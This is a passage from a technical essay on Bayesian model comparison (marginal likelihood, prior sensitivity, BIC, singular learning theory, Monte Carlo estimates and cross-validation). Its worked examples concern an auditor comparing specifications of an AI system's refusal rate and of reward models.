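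With several parameters, the penalty depends on how much the data narrow each one. Rougier and Priebe work out the flexibility of a linear model with Gaussian noise, which is the usual likelihood for a reward fitted to ratings. With noise of standard deviation $s$ and a zero-centred Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$ on each weight, it is

$$\text{flexibility} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_0^2\, e_j}{s^2}\right) + \frac{\lVert\hat{\theta}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

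where $e_j$ measures how strongly the features vary in direction $j$ across the rated outputs. (Formally, it is an eigenvalue of the feature matrix multiplied by its own transpose.) If the data contain no variation in some direction, $e_j$ is zero and that direction adds nothing to the sum. A reward with 2,048 features and 100 ratings has at most 100 directions with a penalty, so counting its parameters would greatly overstate its complexity.

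Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, show that with a suitable prior, a model can have more parameters without being more complex. They fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy observations of a step function, and varied the highest frequency from 0 to 11. When every wave had the same prior variance, the evidence peaked at about six frequencies. They then made the prior variance shrink with the cube of the frequency, so that the prior favoured smooth curves however many waves the model contained. The peak disappeared, and beyond a certain size, adding waves changed neither the evidence nor the predictions. In a model with 200 frequencies, the evidence still favoured a particular rate of shrinkage, which shows that it was penalising the complexity of the curves rather than the number of coefficients.

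Lotfi and colleagues used a similar model to show the effect of a poor prior. They generated 100 observations from waves of nine frequencies whose sizes fell off quickly, and compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one. Both models gave every wave equal prior variance. The log evidence was 28.9 for the larger model and 53.8 for the smaller one, even though the larger model fitted much better and was the only one that could represent the truth. The smaller model kept its lead until nearly 300 observations. Giving the nine-frequency model a prior that matched how the waves were generated improved its evidence, but its fit after about 50 observations was nearly identical to its fit under the original prior.

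### Whether prior sensitivity is a defect

*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) lists this sensitivity among the failures of Bayesian practice. Strong data will overwhelm a vague prior in the posterior, and analysts often justify vague priors on that basis. But the marginal likelihood remains sensitive to the prior even when the data are strong, so a prior that nobody thought about can decide the comparison. Having everyone use the same conventional prior does not obviously help. According to *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*, the recommended default scales usually bias the Bayes factor towards or against the null hypothesis.

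Defenders reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* argues that the parameters of psychological models correspond to variables that psychologists have theories about, and that the range of the prior can express those theories. A measure that ignored the prior would then ignore part of the theory. Lotfi and colleagues also deny that sensitivity to the prior is a defect, since the evidence is meant to score the prior.

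Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* also argues that Bayes factors give the same result whether the data are analysed all at once, in batches or one at a time, only because they depend on the prior. Suppose the 100 prompts arrive in two batches of 50, each with 30 refusals. The first batch favours the fixed rate by 2.1 to 1. If the auditor started the second batch from a fresh uniform prior, it would give the same ratio, and multiplying the two would give 4.6 to 1 instead of the correct 1.1 to 1. The auditor must instead use the posterior from the first batch as the prior for the second, which then favours the unknown rate by 1.9 to 1.

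The defence is convincing when the prior has a known source. If earlier versions of the system refused between 40% and 80% of similar prompts, the narrower range is a real prediction, and the specification deserves credit if that prediction comes true. The defence is much weaker for a reward model with thousands of unnamed weights. MacKay argues that the details of the prior matter less in larger problems because the Occam factors become so large. That may be right in relative terms, but the absolute effect grows with the number of parameters. Doubling the prior width of 2,048 well-determined weights lowers the log evidence by about 1,400 nats, which could easily exceed the difference in log evidence between two reasonable reward models.

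The prior's scale matters much less for some questions about behaviour. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* finds no such sensitivity when researchers compare informative hypotheses, which restrict the range or order of parameters without fixing them at exact values. For example, the auditor could ask whether the refusal rate is above or below one half. Sixty refusals favour "above" by about 42 to 1 with a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and by practically the same amount with one from 0.2 to 0.8.

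For the other questions, the auditor should report how the result changes with the prior. *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* (2013) recounts the default advice of the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery to recalculate the Bayes factor with the key prior settings doubled and halved. In the refusal example, the Bayes factor in favour of the flexible specification is 2.3 with a prior range of 0.4 to 0.8, 4.4 with a range half as wide (0.5 to 0.7), and 1.1 with a range twice as wide (0.2 to 1). None of these is strong evidence, so the auditor should not choose between the specifications on this log alone.

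Refitting a large model for every prior can be prohibitively expensive, as *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) points out. *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) instead reweights parameter values that the analyst has already drawn from the posterior. The method rests on the identity

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(D \mid M)}{p(D \mid M)} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D, M)}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta \mid M)}{p(\theta \mid M)}\right]$$

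Almost all posterior draws from the uniform prior fall between 0.4 and 0.8, where the narrower prior has 2.5 times the density. The average density ratio is therefore 2.5, which matches the change in the evidence found above. The estimate becomes unreliable if the new prior puts most of its weight on values that are rare among the existing draws.

### Exact integrals and the Laplace approximation

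The integral has an exact solution when the prior and the likelihood have matching forms. For refusals, a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ is the matching prior, and the evidence for one particular sequence of responses is

$$p(D \mid M) = \frac{B(a+k,\; b+n-k)}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The uniform prior is the case $a = b = 1$. *Model Comparison and Posterior Predictive Checks* derives the general rule, and includes linear regression with Gaussian noise. An auditor who has ratings and a reward that is linear in fixed features can therefore calculate the evidence exactly. This stops working if the data are pairwise preferences, or if training also changes the network that produces the features.

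The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on its peak. With $d$ parameters,

$$\ln p(D \mid M) \approx \ln p(D \mid \hat{\theta}, M) + \ln p(\hat{\theta} \mid M) + \frac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det A$$

where $A$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the log posterior curves downwards at its peak. For the refusals, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.049, and the estimate is 0.0100, compared with the exact 0.0099. The result depends slightly on how one writes the parameter. If the auditor uses the log odds of refusal instead of the rate, the estimate falls from 0.00997 to 0.00988.

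The Laplace approximation suits a Bradley–Terry reward with fixed features and a Gaussian prior on the weights, because that posterior has only one peak. It is much less suitable when training adjusts the whole network. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so every good fit has many identical copies, and the approximation's bell curve covers only one. Lotfi and colleagues show this with a single parameter $w$ that affects the data only through $\sin(w)$. As they widened the prior, it covered more equally good values of $w$, and the true evidence stayed roughly constant. The Laplace estimate kept falling because it included only one of those values.

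The size of the Hessian is a further obstacle. It has about 4 million entries for 2,048 weights, which is manageable, but 10¹⁸ for a billion weights. Analysts therefore keep only its diagonal or certain blocks, which takes the estimate further from the true evidence. Lotfi and colleagues computed such estimates for 25 image classifiers. With a tight prior on the weights, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate on new images. As the prior became wider, the correlation turned negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. They did not test reward models, but those have the same kind of weights, and usually more.

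### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies the Laplace formula by keeping only the terms that grow with the number of observations $n$:

$$\ln p(D \mid M) \approx \ln p(D \mid \hat{\theta}, M) - \frac{d}{2}\ln n$$

(Many textbooks multiply this by −2, so that lower is better.) It needs only the best fit and the number of parameters. In the refusal example, BIC multiplies 0.0812 by $1/\sqrt{100}$, which gives 0.0081. It gives the same answer for any prior whose range includes 0.6:

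| Probability of 60 refusals | Prior from 0 to 1 | Prior from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 0.5 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 |
| Unknown rate, exact | 0.0099 | 0.0248 |
| Unknown rate, Laplace | 0.0100 | 0.0249 |
| Unknown rate, BIC | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |

With the narrower prior, BIC favours the fixed rate by 1.3 to 1, when the flexible specification should lead by 2.3 to 1. More data would not remove the error, because BIC drops terms that approach a constant. That constant matters less only as the difference between the log-likelihoods grows. Rougier and Priebe warn that $\ln n$ grows so slowly that it may outweigh the dropped terms only when $n$ is enormous, and they recommend estimating the evidence directly.

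BIC can rule out a large reward model however well it predicts. With 2,048 weights and 5,000 comparisons, its penalty is about 8,700 nats. A reward model that predicted every preference with certainty would beat random guessing by only 3,500 nats, so BIC would favour guessing. Even with perfect predictions, a model of that size would need about 14,000 comparisons to beat guessing under BIC.

### Singular models

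BIC's penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ per parameter assumes a regular model, in which every parameter has its own detectable effect on the predictions. Neural networks are singular, meaning that at some parameter settings, certain changes to the parameters don't change the output. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) notes that BIC may not approximate the evidence at such points. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that using the wrong formula for how the evidence grows can lead to choosing the wrong model.

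The mathematician Sumio Watanabe derived the correct form for large samples:

$$\ln p(D \mid M) \approx \ln p(D \mid \theta^*, M) - \lambda \ln n + (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a parameter value that gives the best possible predictions. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ and the whole number $m$ both depend on the shape of the set of such values. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) explains that $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$ in a regular model, which gives BIC's penalty, and that $\lambda$ is typically smaller than $d/2$ in a singular one.

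A reward with two weights in successive layers, $a \times b \times x$ for some feature $x$, shows why. The data can determine only the product $ab$, because doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the reward unchanged. BIC subtracts $\ln n$ for the two parameters, but the learning coefficient is 1/2, so the correct penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$. With 1,000 comparisons, BIC subtracts 6.9 nats instead of 3.5, which changes the odds by a factor of 32. If the true product is zero, $m$ is 2, and the correct penalty is smaller by another 1.9 nats. The low-rank adapters that developers often use to fine-tune reward models also multiply two matrices, so they have the same kind of redundancy.

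BIC can also be too lenient. Lotfi and colleagues observe that it often favours models with too few constraints, because the fit dominates the score. This happens when the prior is very wide, so that the data narrow the parameters far more than BIC allows for. An auditor therefore cannot correct BIC by assuming it is always too strict or always too lenient.

The learning coefficient is difficult to use in practice. It depends on the true process, which the auditor does not know, as well as on the model and the prior. To use the singular BIC, someone must derive the coefficients for each new family of models, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* does preparatory work for this in one family. Watanabe's theory also applies only to large samples, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version for finite samples.

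For neural networks, researchers estimate a local learning coefficient around the trained weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of those weights as a small Bayesian model. The estimate can indicate that one trained reward model is effectively simpler than another with the same number of weights. It does not give the model evidence for either, because that requires averaging the likelihood over the whole prior.

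### The variational lower bound

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simple distribution $q$. It maximises a lower bound on the log evidence, which Bou and colleagues used to fit their reward. The bound falls short of the log evidence by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D, M))$. Unlike the Laplace approximation, it accounts for the average fit over $q$ and not only the curvature at one point. Lotfi and colleagues consider it preferable when the posterior has an irregular shape.

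The usual choice of $q$, a separate Gaussian for each weight, ignores correlations between weights. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with correlation $\rho$, the best such $q$ loses $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats, which is 0.8 nats when $\rho = 0.9$. If the 2,048 weights of a reward formed 1,024 pairs with that correlation, the total loss would be 850 nats. Features taken from inside a language model often overlap, so such losses are likely.

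This makes the bound risky for comparing specifications, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the Bayes factor. If one specification has nearly independent features and the other has overlapping ones, the second's bound falls further below its evidence, so it may score lower even when its evidence is higher.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

A more direct method is to draw parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods. This works for a single refusal rate, because about one draw in eight lands near a good value. With ten parameters, each as well determined as that rate, only about one draw in 1.4 billion would land near good values for all of them.

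Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) gets around this by introducing the data gradually. The analyst draws a set of parameter values, or particles, from the prior, and raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$ that increases in steps from 0 to 1. At each step, the analyst weights every particle by its likelihood raised to the size of the increase, and records the average weight. Particles with high weights are copied and those with low weights are dropped, after which random moves spread the copies out again. The product of the average weights estimates the evidence:

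$$\hat{p}(D \mid M) = \prod_{t} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(D \mid \theta_i^{(t)}, M)^{\beta_t - \beta_{t-1}}$$

The estimate can be badly wrong if the particles miss an important region or if repeated copying leaves only a few distinct values. Running the procedure several times reveals some of these failures, but it won't reveal a region that every run misses.

The main difficulty for reward models is the amount of computation. A run with 100 particles, 20 steps and 5 moves per step evaluates the likelihood of the full data set about 10,000 times. That is easy for a linear reward on stored features. A network with billions of weights would require keeping 100 copies of the network and running each over all the data 100 times. Lotfi and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had successfully used sampling methods to estimate the evidence of models with millions of parameters.

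The most trustworthy option for a neural reward model is therefore to freeze every layer except the last and put a prior on that layer's weights. The Laplace approximation and SMC both work there, so their estimates can be checked against each other. The network must have learned its features from data other than the comparisons being scored. Otherwise the evidence leaves out the penalty for fitting those features and is too high.

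### An extra penalty in the Model Discovery Agent

Even with a good estimate of the integral, some researchers add a penalty of their own. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that searches for scientific models of chemical reactions, blood glucose and neurons. A language model proposes candidate mechanisms, and numerical routines fit them and estimate their evidence with SMC or BIC. The system can also give each candidate a prior probability that falls with its number of free parameters $C$:

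$$p(M) \propto e^{-\kappa C}$$

Murphy tunes $\kappa$ on validation data for some problems. The default is 0, but the neuron runs with SMC used 2, which divides the prior odds by 7.4 for every parameter. In the refusal example, a $\kappa$ of 2 would favour the fixed rate by 8 to 1 instead of 1.1 to 1. With the narrower prior, it would change the odds from 2.3 to 1 in favour of the unknown rate to 3.2 to 1 against it.

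Rougier and Priebe suggest asking what deficiency in the evidence the extra penalty is supposed to correct. Murphy's account suggests that the deficiency lies in the priors. Each parameter has a uniform prior, and the language model may propose its bounds after seeing the data. Tightening the bounds around a good fit then raises the evidence for no good reason. In the refusal example, an auditor who saw the 60 refusals and then chose a range of 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the evidence by a factor of 2.5. Murphy therefore describes the results as approximate weights for prediction, not calibrated Bayes factors, and suggests fixing the bounds in advance or scoring new bounds only on later data. Either precaution addresses the cause, whereas a penalty per parameter applies equally whether or not a candidate's bounds were fitted to the data.

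Murphy's comparison does not show which estimate of the evidence is better. On 12 simulated chemistry problems, after 15 observations, the version with BIC had about a third of the squared prediction error of the version with SMC. But only the SMC version used the extra penalty, and the two versions treated the parameters differently. The extra penalty of 2 nats was larger than BIC's entire penalty, which is 1.4 nats per parameter at 15 observations, and it was added to the Occam factor that SMC already included. The SMC version may therefore have had the larger error because it favoured models that were too small.

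Tuning $\kappa$ on validation data also makes the score a combination of the marginal likelihood and a measure of held-out performance. This score can be a sensible way to choose a model for prediction, but an auditor can no longer read the weights as the probability that each mechanism is the true one.

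## Held-out squared error, and where its verdict differs from the evidence

Held-out squared error needs no prior or integral. The auditor randomly divides the prompts into a fitting set and a test set, fits each specification to the fitting set, and then freezes its parameters. Each fitted specification predicts a refusal probability for every test prompt, and the auditor averages the squared differences between these predictions and what the system did. If the log holds several responses to each prompt, the auditor first averages the squared errors within each prompt so that every prompt counts equally.

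All samples of a prompt have to stay on the same side of the split between fitting and test sets. Suppose a system always refuses 80% of prompts and always answers the rest, and the log holds 20 samples of each prompt. The adjustable account gives every prompt its own refusal rate, while the fixed rule gives every prompt a refusal probability of 0.8. If ten samples of every prompt go into the fitting set and ten into the test set, the adjustable account predicts refusal with probability 11/12 or 1/12, and its squared error is 0.007, compared with 0.16 for the fixed rule. On new prompts, the adjustable account has no data to fit and predicts 0.5, so its error rises to 0.25, while the fixed rule's stays at 0.16. Splitting by sample therefore tests only whether an account can predict further runs of the same prompts. Reworded versions of a prompt also have to stay on the same side, and for an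 agent, the whole task usually does too.

The result to report is the difference between two candidates, with its standard error. For test prompt $j$, with predictions $\hat{y}_{1j}$ and $\hat{y}_{2j}$,

$$d_j = (y_j - \hat{y}_{1j})^2 - (y_j - \hat{y}_{2j})^2, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}\,) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences over $m$ test prompts. Taking the difference prompt by prompt removes most of the noise that the candidates share. If the true refusal rate is 0.6 and the candidates predict 0.6 and 0.65, the standard error is about 28% of what the auditor would get by treating the two averages as independent.

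If the log is short, the auditor can use cross-validation: divide the prompts into, say, ten parts and test on each part in turn after fitting to the other nine. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single prompt. The standard error is only approximate because the fits share most of their data.

### How many prompts a verdict needs

In the refusal example, one specification fixes the rate at 0.5 and the other uses a rate of 0.598, fitted to 60 refusals in 100 prompts. If the true rate is 0.6, the expected squared error on new prompts is 0.250 for the fixed rate and 0.240 for the fitted rate. The difference for a single prompt has a standard deviation of nearly 0.1, so with 100 test prompts the expected gap of 0.010 is about one standard error, and the fixed rate has a 13% chance of having the lower error. The expected gap reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors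 at about 355 test prompts, in addition to those used for fitting.

The evidence does not require a separate test set, so it can use all 200 prompts (100 for fitting, 100 for testing). If the AI refused 120 of them, the evidence would favour the unknown rate by 4.9 to 1, which is still only moderate support.

Using held-out squared error instead of held-out log score does not change the choice here. On any 100 test prompts, the fitted rate has the lower squared error and the higher log score if the system refuses at least 55, and the fixed rate does if it refuses fewer. When the evidence and held-out error favour different rates in this example, it is because the evidence also includes the predictions made before and during fitting.

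### What squared error penalises and what it leaves out

Held-out error penalises flexibility only to the extent that it causes overfitting. If the true rate were 0.5, a rate fitted to 100 prompts would miss it by about 0.05 on average and raise the squared error from 0.2500 to 0.2524. With 1,000 prompts, the increase would be a tenth as large. When the auditor fits a linear reward to 1,000 ratings, ten useless features add only about 1% to the squared error.

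By contrast, if exactly half the prompts end in refusal, the evidence increasingly favours the fixed rate as prompts accumulate, by 8 to 1 after 100 prompts, 25 to 1 after 1,000 and 80 to 1 after 10,000. The prior also affects held-out error much less than it affects the evidence. Narrowing the prior on the refusal rate raised the evidence but hardly changed the next prediction, so the squared error is almost the same under both priors.

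For ratings, squared error uses only the predicted mean. Suppose two specifications both predict a mean rating of 4, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, they have the same squared error, but the first has a log score about 0.65 nats per rating better. An auditor who wants to know how often a system's output will score below 2 also needs the predicted spread.

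For yes-or-no outcomes, the predicted probability does determine the spread, but squared error gives little weight to mistakes about rare events. Suppose a system breaks a rule once in 1,000 prompts, and one specification predicts this rate while another predicts one in 100,000. After ten violations in 10,000 prompts, the first specification's log score is better by 36 nats, but its mean squared error is lower by only about one millionth. The auditor might well dismiss the gap in squared error, although the second specification understates the risk by a factor of 100.

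### The evidence as a form of cross-validation

The marginal likelihood and cross-validation are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible size of the held-out set. Let $S(p)$ be the average log score per held-out observation when the specification learns from $n-p$ observations and predicts the other $p$, averaged over every way of choosing them. Then

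$$\ln p(D \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p)$$

The proof averages the chain rule over every ordering of the data, which is valid because the order does not affect the evidence. The term for the fifth observation, for example, becomes the average score for predicting one observation from four others. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes the average as a random draw in which one first chooses how many observations to leave out, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones.

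Three responses are enough to check the result. With a uniform prior on the refusal rate, two refusals and one answer in a given order have a probability of 1/12, which is a log probability of −2.485 nats. The average log score for predicting each response is −0.693 from no data, −0.868 from one other response, and −0.924 from the other two. These add up to −2.485.

All training-set sizes count equally, so the evidence gives a lot of weight to predictions made from very little data. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. With 100 prompts, these are the predictions made from zero to nine earlier prompts. The term with no training data depends entirely on the prior.

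In their regression example, they generated 100 points from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and curvature, the log evidence was −158.8 for the constant, −156.3 for the line and −157.8 for the curve. When they raised the variance to 10,000, the line fell to −160.8 and the curve to −166.9, leaving the constant with the highest evidence. In a second example, on diabetes data from 332 people, the evidence no longer favoured including a third risk factor after they widened the prior, although the factor's estimated effect hardly changed.

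Fong and Holmes suggest leaving out the early terms, so that each specification is first trained on, for example, 10% or 50% of the data. After training on 10%, the straight line won at every prior variance they tried. But this training also weakens the penalty for flexibility. At the widest prior, the line led the curve by 1.4 nats after training on 10% of the data and by only 0.2 nats after training on 90% (both rescaled to the full 100 points). They also warn that averaging over many random splits can be unstable for yes-or-no data. In a few splits, nearly all the refusals end up in the training part, and the resulting very poor score can dominate the average, so a median or trimmed mean is safer.

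No similar decomposition exists for squared error. Fong and Holmes prove that, among scores of the kind they consider, only the log score gives a total that does not depend on the order of the data. For two refusals followed by an answer, the squared errors of the successive predictions add up to 0.924. If the answer comes first, they add up to 0.944. An auditor who uses squared error therefore has to decide how much data the candidates should learn from before scoring begins, and which candidate scores best may depend on that decision.

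### When one candidate is true

If the true refusal rate is 0.5, both specifications in the refusal example can represent it, and the fixed rate is the simpler one. As the log grows, the evidence becomes ever more likely to identify it. Leave-one-out validation does not. The table gives the probability of wrongly choosing the flexible specification, calculated from the binomial distribution:

| Prompts | Leave-one-out squared error | Evidence |
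|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.3% |

With more data, the fitted rate gets closer to 0.5, so fitting it adds less error, but the chance fluctuations in the comparison shrink just as fast. The chance that an unnecessary parameter seems useful therefore levels off at about 16% instead of falling to zero. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 proof by Jun Shao that leave-one-out validation has the same problem when used to choose among linear models. Validation finds the true model reliably only if the held-out share approaches 100% as the data grow. Such a split tests how well candidates predict from relatively little data, and the model evidence includes many such tests.

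A simulated die roll shows what happens when the flexible candidate has many unnecessary parameters. Suppose an auditor rolls a 100-sided die 10,000 times. One candidate gives every face the same probability, and the other learns all 100 probabilities from the rolls, starting from a uniform prior. If the die is biased, so that half the faces have a probability of 1/200 each and the other half 3/200 each, both methods clearly favour the flexible candidate. It leads by about 1,100 nats on the evidence and 1,260 on the total leave-one-out log score.

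With a fair die, the evidence favours the simple candidate by about 190 nats, and this lead keeps growing with the number of rolls. The leave-one-out lead stays at only about 50 nats however many rolls the auditor adds. Over 10,000 rolls, that is 0.005 nats per roll, because the flexible candidate's fitted probabilities are by then close to those of a fair die. But 50 nats is far more than chance fluctuations would produce, so leave-one-out still picks the simple candidate almost every time. The persistent error in the refusal table is therefore mainly a problem for candidates that differ by a few parameters.

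Choosing a needlessly flexible specification does little harm if only predictions matter, but the two candidates can still differ in what else they imply. If the simple die candidate is right because the die is symmetrical, its faces should be equal when measured with calipers, while the flexible candidate implies nothing about the die's shape. Similarly, a refusal rate of exactly 0.5 might come from a random switch in the system's code, which an auditor could look for.

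These results assume that at least one candidate contains the true process. If none does, there is no simplest true specification, and the two criteria can select different candidates even with unlimited data.

### Evidence against the evidence

The case against using the marginal likelihood to predict performance became much more prominent in 2022, when the paper by Lotfi and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their example with sine and cosine waves compares a three-frequency model with a nine-frequency model, and only the nine-frequency model can represent the truth. Between 50 and 296 observations, the nine-frequency model predicted new data better, but the three-frequency model had the higher evidence. The two measures agreed outside that range, favouring the three-frequency model below 50 observations and the nine-frequency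 model above 296.

An auditor's log can easily fall into such a middle range. Collecting more data may at first make the evidence a worse guide to prediction. The auditor can't tell from the evidence alone where the range begins or ends, but can see it by plotting each candidate's average score for each successive prediction. If the curves have crossed but the totals have not, the candidate with the higher evidence is no longer the better predictor.

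Lotfi and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained six types of image classifier on between 250 and 45,000 images and estimated the evidence with the Laplace approximation. Higher evidence went with better predictions on new images when the training sets were small, and with worse predictions when they were larger. In their separate test of 25 classifiers, a wide prior had made the relationship negative, and tuning the prior's width for each layer made it positive again. Tuning one width for the whole network did not help for plain convolutional networks. They see no general rule for how many such settings to tune.

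The network results support their argument less strongly than the wave model does. Some of the negative relationship comes from the Laplace approximation, which penalises networks with many parameters more heavily than the true evidence would. They calculated the evidence exactly for the wave model, so approximation cannot explain the disagreement there.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the first $m-1$ terms of the chain rule:

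$$\ln p(D_m, \dots, D_n \mid D_1, \dots, D_{m-1}, M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \ln p(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}, M)$$

The conditional marginal likelihood, averaged over all orderings of the data, is the score that Fong and Holmes had proposed. Both build on the intrinsic Bayes factor, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced in 1996 to compare models with infinitely wide priors. Lotfi and colleagues give a different reason for using the conditional marginal likelihood. They argue that someone choosing a trained model should score the model as it is after training.

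The conditional score differs slightly from an ordinary held-out log score, because the specification keeps learning while the auditor tests it. Suppose the 100 prompts in the refusal example come in two halves, each with 30 refusals:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Log evidence, all 100 prompts | fixed rate leads by 0.09 nats |
| Conditional log evidence, second half given the first | unknown rate leads by 0.67 nats |
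| Held-out log score, second half, no further learning | unknown rate leads by 1.0 nats |
| Held-out squared error, second half | 0.250 for the fixed rate, 0.240 for the unknown rate |

The unknown rate has a smaller lead on the conditional score than on the ordinary held-out score because the conditional score still contains part of the Occam factor. The posterior narrows further when the second half of the data is added, which lowers the unknown rate's conditional score by another 0.34 nats. The squared-error gap is three quarters of a standard error. The conditional lead also depends on the split. It is 0.67 nats for this split, but averages about 0.42 nats over all ways of choosing the first 50 prompts.

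For the wave model, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on about 85 of the 100 points and reported conditional scores of 28.9 for the larger model and 11.45 for the smaller one. The 28.9 must be a mistake, because with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the remaining 15 or 16 points cannot have a log density above about 22. It is also the same number as the larger model's ordinary log evidence. The larger model probably does have the higher conditional score, since it was already the better predictor after 50 points.

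They also used the conditional score to tune models and then measured squared error on new data. The first task was to estimate the angle of a person's head from a photograph, using a neural network combined with a Gaussian process (a regression method that puts the prior directly on functions). In one version, the mean squared error was 0.066 after tuning with the conditional score and 0.12 after tuning with the full evidence. In another, the errors were 0.076 and 0.10, respectively. Based on the reported standard errors, both improvements are smaller than one standard error of the difference. On a second task, recognising handwritten characters of a new kind, tuning with the conditional score gave higher accuracy in two of three versions and lower accuracy in the third.

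An auditor who leaves out the early terms can still overfit. If they try thousands of priors and keep the one with the best conditional score, that score no longer measures performance on unseen data, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. Held-out squared error has the same problem. The usual precaution is to keep a final test set that plays no part in the choice.

### Kirsch's reply

In a reply published by ICLR Blogposts in 2024, Andreas Kirsch argues that the conditional marginal likelihood is close to cross-validation and shares some of its weaknesses. An ordinary validation score measures how well a model predicts at one point in its training, and the conditional score adds up such measurements over a stretch of the learning curve. It therefore suits a predictor that keeps learning, such as a language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For a model that stays fixed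 after training, Kirsch prefers cross-validation.

His regression experiment has 64 features and up to 500 training points, and compares three settings of the prior and the noise. The full evidence failed to identify the best predictor. The conditional score, calculated on the second half of the available data, identified it only after about 400 points. As in the wave model, the problem is that a candidate with an unsuitable prior learns slowly but ends up predicting best. Dropping the first half of the terms helps only if the learning curves have crossed by the halfway point.

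Kirsch also found an error in the first version of the network experiments. The code calculated the ordinary held-out log score of networks trained on 80% of the data instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and replied that it had affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected result was qualitatively the same, and that most of their experiments used exact calculations.

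Kirsch still disagrees with Lotfi and colleagues about which score better predicts a network's accuracy. Kirsch concludes from the published plots that the held-out log score calculated by mistake predicted accuracy better than the corrected conditional score. In their final paper, Lotfi and colleagues describe the two scores as similar when the held-out score also averages over the posterior, and find the conditional score better only when the held-out score comes from a single fitted network. Either way, the network experiments give an auditor no reason to replace an ordinary held-out log score with the conditional one.

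The comparison with the full evidence was also uneven. For the conditional score, Lotfi and colleagues used 5% of the training data to tune the width of the approximate posterior for the best accuracy, then scored the network's predictions on another 15%. They estimated the full evidence from the weights with the standard Laplace formula. Part of the conditional score's advantage may therefore come from how they estimated it.

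### Whether high evidence guarantees good predictions

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the evidence with a result from PAC-Bayes theory, which derives guarantees about performance on new data from performance on the training data. Pascal Germain and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the loss on each observation, $-\ln p(y \mid \theta)$, always lies between $a$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected loss of a random draw from the posterior is at most

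$$a + \frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big[1 - e^{a}\big(\delta\, p(D \mid M)\big)^{1/n}\Big]$$

Higher model evidence lowers this limit. The *Primer* calls the debate "far from concluded" and says that the good practical record of model evidence justifies more research.

The refusal example shows that such a guarantee can be too weak to be useful. With a prior range of 0.4 to 0.8, the loss on each prompt lies between 0.22 and 1.61 nats. After 60 refusals in 100 prompts, and with $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.94 nats. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so an auditor could do better than the guarantee without any data. Even unlimited data would lower the guarantee only to 0.89 nats. The flexible specification does predict better than a coin toss, but this bound is too loose to show it, though tighter bounds exist.

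Lotfi and colleagues raise two further objections. The guarantee covers a single random draw from the posterior, while Bayesian predictions average over many draws and are often much better. It also holds only if the analyst fixes the specification before seeing the data. Comparing several candidates loosens the bound, and tuning a prior continuously removes the guarantee. An auditor who tunes a reward model's prior to maximise the evidence therefore cannot rely on it.

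*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) still lists as an open question whether theory can quantify how well the marginal likelihood tracks performance on new data. An auditor can measure the relationship by calculating both scores for a few candidates and testing those candidates on fresh prompts. Agreement in such a small sample is weak evidence of agreement across a wider search, because Lotfi and colleagues found that the relationship could change sign with the size of the training set, the type of network or the width of the prior.

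## Evidence comparisons carried out on AI systems

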